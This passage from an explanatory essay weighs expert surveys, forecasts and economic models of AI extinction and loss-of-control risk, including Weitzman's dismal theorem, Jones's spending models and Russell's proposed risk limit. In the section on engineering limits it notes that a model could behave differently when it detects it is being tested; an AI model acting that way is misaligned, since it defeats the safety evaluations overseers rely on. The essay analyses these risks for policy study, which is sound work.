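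Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers many of these objections in *FAQ*. She explains that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. The median would not have changed even if the 5% who dropped out were all the least worried. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median as everyone else, 5%.

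This is a strong reply to the claim that worried volunteers created the result, but only 15% of the people invited responded in 2023, and 10% in 2024. In 2024, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as others, they would make up about 34% of everyone AI Impacts contacted. If they were three times as likely, they would make up about 26%. Selection could therefore halve the 51% figure, but it would have to be much stronger for these researchers to be a very small minority.

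Grace also doubts that people write 5% when they mean a tiny fraction of 1%, since someone who wanted a small whole number would choose 0% or 1%. That seems right, and the many answers above 10% are even harder to explain as mistakes. But the effect of the "1 in X" format suggests that some people have no settled probability in mind before a survey asks for one.

Grace's reply is weakest on Dietterich's point about careful analysis, which she largely concedes. She calls the answers rough estimates and says they disprove the claim that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction. She also acknowledges that AI Impacts can't tell how much of the risk respondents assign to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. A headline that gives 5% as the chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates the survey's findings.

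Surveys with open-ended questions give a different impression. Portfolio cites one of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This appears to be a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which Grace criticises for its response rate of only 4%. The two results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. Similarly, 83% of respondents to AI Impacts' own 2024 survey thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% thought the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals.

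### The outcome almost nobody asks about

None of the surveys in the table has a separate question about permanent loss of societal infrastructure. AI Impacts' question might cover it if respondents considered a permanent collapse a form of severe disempowerment, but the wording doesn't specify this. FRI's questions about mass death and the Delphi study's catastrophic level would include a sufficiently deadly collapse even if the survivors rebuilt.

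FRI's 2026 panel considered infrastructure failures quite likely. When forecasters explained how AI might kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, they most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors introduced by AI into critical infrastructure. But FRI didn't ask whether such failures could spread worldwide or become impossible to repair, so we can't use its results to estimate the probability of irreversible collapse.

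There is also little separate data on permanent disempowerment. The closest FRI question was whether at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert put the chance at roughly 25% if AI progress is rapid. Such a shift would be a grave loss, but it would not by itself be permanent disempowerment of humanity, because countries can become democratic again and most people would live elsewhere.

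### Who treats catastrophe as a tail

Superforecasters clearly treat both extinction and mass death from AI as tail events. FRI's experts do too, even when they assume rapid progress, since economists would still count their 10% estimate as part of the tail. The typical AI researcher now also gives about 10%, but for a broader outcome with no deadline.

AI safety leaders are harder to classify. A typical member of this group doesn't expect permanent catastrophe, but puts its chance at one in four, which is too high to call remote. The nine who gave 70% or more do expect it, as does Yampolskiy. Irving, who gives it even odds, is on the boundary between expecting it and not. Soares and Yudkowsky expect extinction, but only if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods.

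Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, 9.7% expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run, while 48.5% expected a fairly or very good one. In the same poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Many more of these researchers seem to take a disaster seriously than expect one.

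## Why an unlikely catastrophe can still decide policy

Policymakers who treat an AI catastrophe as a tail risk can act on it without believing that it will happen. Homeowners similarly insure against fire, even though the annual chance of one is about 1 in 300. A minister can fund safety testing on the same reasoning, and someone who puts the risk at 1% can support the same law as someone who puts it at 20%. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh argues that prevention can be worthwhile without a "50–50 chance" of disaster when the whole species could be lost.

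Insurance is an imperfect comparison, because nobody could collect a payout after extinction. Money spent on this risk has to go to prevention, which is politically harder. Leigh points out that future generations can't vote for prevention, each country can hope others will pay for it, and a government that succeeds has no visible result to point to.

### Expected loss

The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Eight billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of extinction carries an expected loss of 80 million lives, more than the number of people who die each year.

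Suppose a policy would cut that risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. It would save eight million lives in expectation. If we value preventing a death at $1 million, about a tenth of the American figure, the policy is worth $8 trillion, or roughly 7% of the world's annual output. If the risk is only 0.01% and the policy still cuts it by a tenth, it is worth $80 billion. Two officials whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 100 could therefore both support the policy if it costs $10 billion.

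This calculation counts only deaths, so it gives permanent disempowerment an expected loss of zero if nobody dies. Including it requires judging how bad it would be. For someone who thinks disempowerment is half as bad as extinction, a 2% chance of disempowerment is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction.

Counting future generations makes the expected number of lives protected far larger. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with eight billion people born each century. That is 80 trillion future people, so the policy that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9% protects 80 billion lives in expectation instead of eight million. Even a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk would protect 80,000 lives in expectation, compared with eight if we count only people alive today.

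Economists usually discount future benefits, often by 3% to 5% a year. Leigh thinks this makes sense for income but not for lives. At 5%, one life today would count for more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. But without any discount, the distant future outweighs almost everything else, and some people reject that too. As the example above shows, a government can have good reason to act on a 1% risk without settling how much to discount future lives.

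### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Multiplying probability by harm works only if the average harm is finite. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that it might not be. His argument starts from the common assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. In a future where almost everything has been lost, a little extra wealth would be enormously valuable. His "dismal theorem" states that, under certain conditions,

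E[u′(C)] = ∞

Here C is future consumption, u′(C) is the value of one extra unit of it, and E means the average over all possible futures. The theorem requires that people are risk-averse, that consumption could fall without limit, and that the probability of extreme losses shrinks slowly as the losses grow. Weitzman argues that this last condition tends to hold for unprecedented disasters, because we can't learn from past experience how rare they are.

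Suppose, with invented numbers, that each further tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely than the last but makes an extra dollar a hundred times more valuable. Each step then adds ten times as much to the average value of an extra dollar as the step before, so the average grows without limit. If each step were instead a thousand times less likely than the last, it would add only a tenth as much as the step before, and the average would be finite.

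Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything they have now to guard against the worst futures. Weitzman avoids this by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on preventing a death. The result then depends heavily on that value, which he thinks is very large.

William Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He had also pointed out that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as a fat tail, and that the usual version of the theorem contains no policy decisions, so it can't be used to work out which action would reduce the danger, or by how much. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* describes another of his objections, that by the theorem's logic the world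 should pay $10 trillion to remove a one in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike, which nobody would do.

The evidence from climate economics is mixed. Anthoff and Tol (2021) found that two of three climate models did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates. They could not reject the theorem when they analyzed published estimates.

The infinite result doesn't carry over to human extinction if we give humanity's survival a finite value. But Weitzman's warning about ignorance still applies. An analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes because their probabilities are hard to estimate may leave out most of the expected loss.

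### What would it be worth paying?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts with the US response to COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP, mostly by limiting economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If preventing an American's death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

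That is the value of removing the risk completely, and spending might remove only a little of it. Jones therefore derives a condition for the share of GDP, s, that a society should spend:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers an effectiveness of 0.01 cautious. Multiplying that by a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 years of average consumption gives 1.8%, so a society that cared nothing for later generations should spend about that share of GDP on reducing the risk.

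His full model gives much higher figures. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the best level of spending.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
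| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| At most a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra present-day population | 29.5% |

Ten years of baseline spending would cost more than 1.5 times annual GDP and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This spending is worthwhile in the model because of the high value placed on lives, not because of an assumption that the money is very effective.

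Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best level of spending is zero once the risk falls below about a quarter of 1%. So the model doesn't support spending on every conceivable threat to humanity.

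The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how much risk spending can remove. Nobody knows what a trillion dollars of safety research would achieve, and Jones chose a wide range because there is so little evidence. The average across the simulations isn't a recommended budget, since a government has to choose one level of spending without knowing which simulation is most accurate. Cheap measures might also do far more good per dollar than the model assumes, which would justify them even if the risk is very low.

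### How much risk would it be worth accepting?

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), models when a society should stop using a dangerous AI. The AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is currently worth about six years of consumption. This ratio rises as people become richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. Society should stop using the AI when this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 if the risk is 1%.

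| Yearly risk | How quickly extra income loses its value | Years of use | Income multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1% | Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 1% | Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |
| 2% | Any of these | 0 | 1 | 0% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the stopping point is a ratio of 5. The ratio is already 6, so the society should never start. Jones says both yearly risks are made up and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk. A difference of one percentage point, far smaller than the disagreement among experts, can decide whether the society should grow rapidly for 40 years or stop immediately.

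The results also depend on how people value wealth. Under the two more cautious assumptions, money can make people only so much better off, so even infinite wealth would not justify a large risk of extinction. The model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which might be better than either using it now or giving it up.

### The risks engineers tolerate

Regulators of dangerous technologies often set a limit on the probability of disaster. In 2025, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a similar limit for AI, asking companies to prove that they could keep the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million.

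| Hazard | Approximate limit or goal |
|---|---|
| A failure that would destroy an airliner (American and European rules) | 1 in a billion per flight hour, for each type of failure |
| Damage to a nuclear reactor's core (United States) | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| A large, early release of radiation (United States) | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| Death of a member of the public from an industrial hazard (United Kingdom) | 1 in 10,000 per year at most |
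| Loss of control of AI (Russell's proposal) | 1 in 100 million per year |

Russell described his limit as in line with nuclear requirements, but it is far stricter than the American goals for reactors. The stricter limit is reasonable because a reactor accident can't kill everyone. If losing control meant extinction, the expected loss under Russell's limit of a one in 100 million chance per year would be 80 lives a year. Under the British limit for individuals, it would be 800,000 lives a year, with about a 1% chance of extinction per century. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade averages over 1% a year, at least a million times Russell's limit.

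A limit on extinction risk also has a precedent. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to make a comparable calculation of the chance of losing control of superintelligence.

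Proving that an AI system meets such a limit would be much harder than setting it. Aircraft engineers can't observe a one-in-a-billion failure directly either, but they can measure how often individual parts fail and add backups that fail independently. Nuclear engineers use much the same approach, and their industry has still fallen short. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, about one every 4,000 reactor-years. AI developers have no comparable failure rates to combine, and a model could behave differently if it detected that it was being tested.

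One compromise is to use probability limits indirectly. Leonie Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use this to set limits on what their models can do. Companies would then base most decisions on those abilities, which they can test more reliably than they can estimate risk. California's SB 53 defines how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic but sets no maximum probability for it.

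### Is this Pascal's mugging?

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to give an enormous number of people happy lives. However little you believe him, he can always name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Critics think arguments about extinction work the same way. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare them with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. They warn that if extinction is bad enough, preventing it becomes everyone's top priority all the time.

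One reply is that people routinely guard against very rare disasters. A jet engine fails in flight only about once in several hundred thousand hours, and such failures hardly ever cause a fatal crash. Airlines still train pilots to land with one engine, and nobody objects that the risk is too small to justify the training. Most estimates of the risk from AI are far higher than the chance of a crash on any one flight.

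But a high risk doesn't by itself make a proposed response sensible, because the value of a response depends on how much it changes the probability of disaster. Suppose an asteroid has an even chance of hitting Earth, and a stranger offers to divert it by chanting if you pay him. Paying him would be foolish because the chanting won't change the asteroid's path.

A government that passes an effective law might lower the risk by one part in a thousand, which isn't a remote chance by ordinary standards. An individual usually has a smaller effect. If 10,000 researchers together lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each would lower it by one in a million on average, which in expectation saves 8,000 people alive today. Dismissing each contribution as too small would mean dismissing the whole effort, although a one-point reduction is clearly worthwhile. Aircraft inspection is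 worthwhile too, although most inspectors will never prevent a crash. But safety work can raise the risk, for example by making a dangerous system easier to sell, so its average effect might be much smaller or even negative.

The objection is strongest when someone multiplies a guess of one in a trillion by trillions of future lives. The expected loss is then large almost entirely because of the number of future lives, and the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a million. The expected-loss argument that counts only people alive today doesn't depend on such numbers.

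### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that nobody has a sound method for estimating the risk. There are no past cases to count, and no theory comparable to the physics that lets astronomers calculate the chance of a giant asteroid strike. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as too weak a basis for restricting what people may do.

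A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very rare dangers are accurate. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would greatly exaggerate every very rare danger, yet it would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to show with confidence that the first was better. Forecasters also have a reason to err on the high side, because one popular rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens.

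This is a strong argument against treating any published figure as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of AI Snake Oil, where the essay first appeared, pointed out in a comment that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If the probabilities are so unreliable, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would backfire, and a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

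Officials can sometimes avoid estimating the total risk of extinction by calculating how much a policy must reduce it to justify the cost. At $1 million per life, the lives of everyone on Earth are worth $8 quadrillion, so a policy that costs $80 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. Officials then have to judge only whether the policy would reduce the risk by at least that much. This is easier to judge for better monitoring of AI systems, which is unlikely to raise the risk, than for a ban, which might push the work into secret laboratories. RAND's study examined what AI would need to cause extinction instead of estimating the probability.

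*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more disciplined way to make the estimates. One team writes a detailed story of a disaster that has never happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the results and start again with a new story.

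The US government runs an exercise in which insurers estimate their losses under detailed scenarios. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, and the instructions specify the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues use this exercise as a model and sketch a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to help prepare a nerve agent attack on the New York subway.

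The method is meant to correct two opposite errors. One is to rely only on past events, which leaves out disasters that haven't happened yet. If an imagined disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion, its expected cost is $500 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it would miss $400 million of that on average. The other error is to find a vivid story too convincing. Because the underwriters don't write the stories, they are freer to judge that a story is extremely unlikely.

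*Dark Speculation* only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimate how much a bomb would cost but not how likely it is, so the exercise is no precedent for estimating probability, which is the harder half of the task. The mathematical model assumes that errors in the estimated losses cancel out on average, which nobody can check for events that have never happened. It also assumes that the average loss is finite, which rules out Weitzman's worst case. The method looks most useful for attacks on power grids or the release of a pathogen, where underwriters know something about the damage. It would help much less with extinction or permanent disempowerment, and it has not yet been tested on AI.

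### What caution would cost

Slowing AI down could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually halve that number, and a one-year delay postponed the benefit by a year. The delay would lead to about 30 million deaths, or nearly 0.4% of everyone alive. Counting only those deaths, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would therefore be enough to justify it, but the delay would be a terrible mistake if it made AI no safer.

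Jones finds the same trade-off in his model of AI and growth. Longer lives are the main exception to his cautious results, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra income does. In a 2025 presentation, Jones put the acceptable risk of extinction at about 25% if AI halves mortality, compared with 2% or less for people who are strongly averse to risk and gain only income. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can therefore rationally accept a far higher risk than an aircraft engineer would tolerate. But there would be much less reason to accept it if less dangerous AI could produce the same cures, or if the cures could wait a few years for better safeguards.

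Many precautions don't require a delay. Leigh distinguishes measures that restrain dangerous abilities from those that strengthen defences, such as monitoring, safety research and rapid detection of new diseases. Companies underinvest in defences because competitors and later generations share the benefits. Public money can correct this while slowing progress only modestly, although the defences it funds probably can't protect people from an AI that is dangerous as soon as somebody builds it.

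### Does the word "tail" understate the risk?

Some people object that the term "tail risk" makes the danger sound remote. Leigh's lecture refers to low-probability tail risks but also cites Ord's estimate of about 10% for the risk from AI alone. A listener who heard only the term might imagine a probability closer to that of a plane crash.

Giving a number doesn't always prevent this confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think the figure would need to be about a thousand times lower for that description to fit.

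The complaint matters because "tail risk" can describe both a 0.1% and a 10% risk of extinction, and the two can call for completely different policies. With Jones's other baseline assumptions, a selfish society should spend nothing to reduce a 0.1% risk. At 10%, the same formula gives about 40% of GDP. No country would spend that much in peacetime, and a government that took the result seriously would probably first consider not building the system.

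The word "tail" is accurate for the typical superforecaster's estimate, and defensible for someone who gives 10% if they state the number. It doesn't fit what Soares and Yudkowsky expect from superintelligence. They think everyone would still die if companies built it with better-funded safeguards, so they want governments to stop companies from building it.
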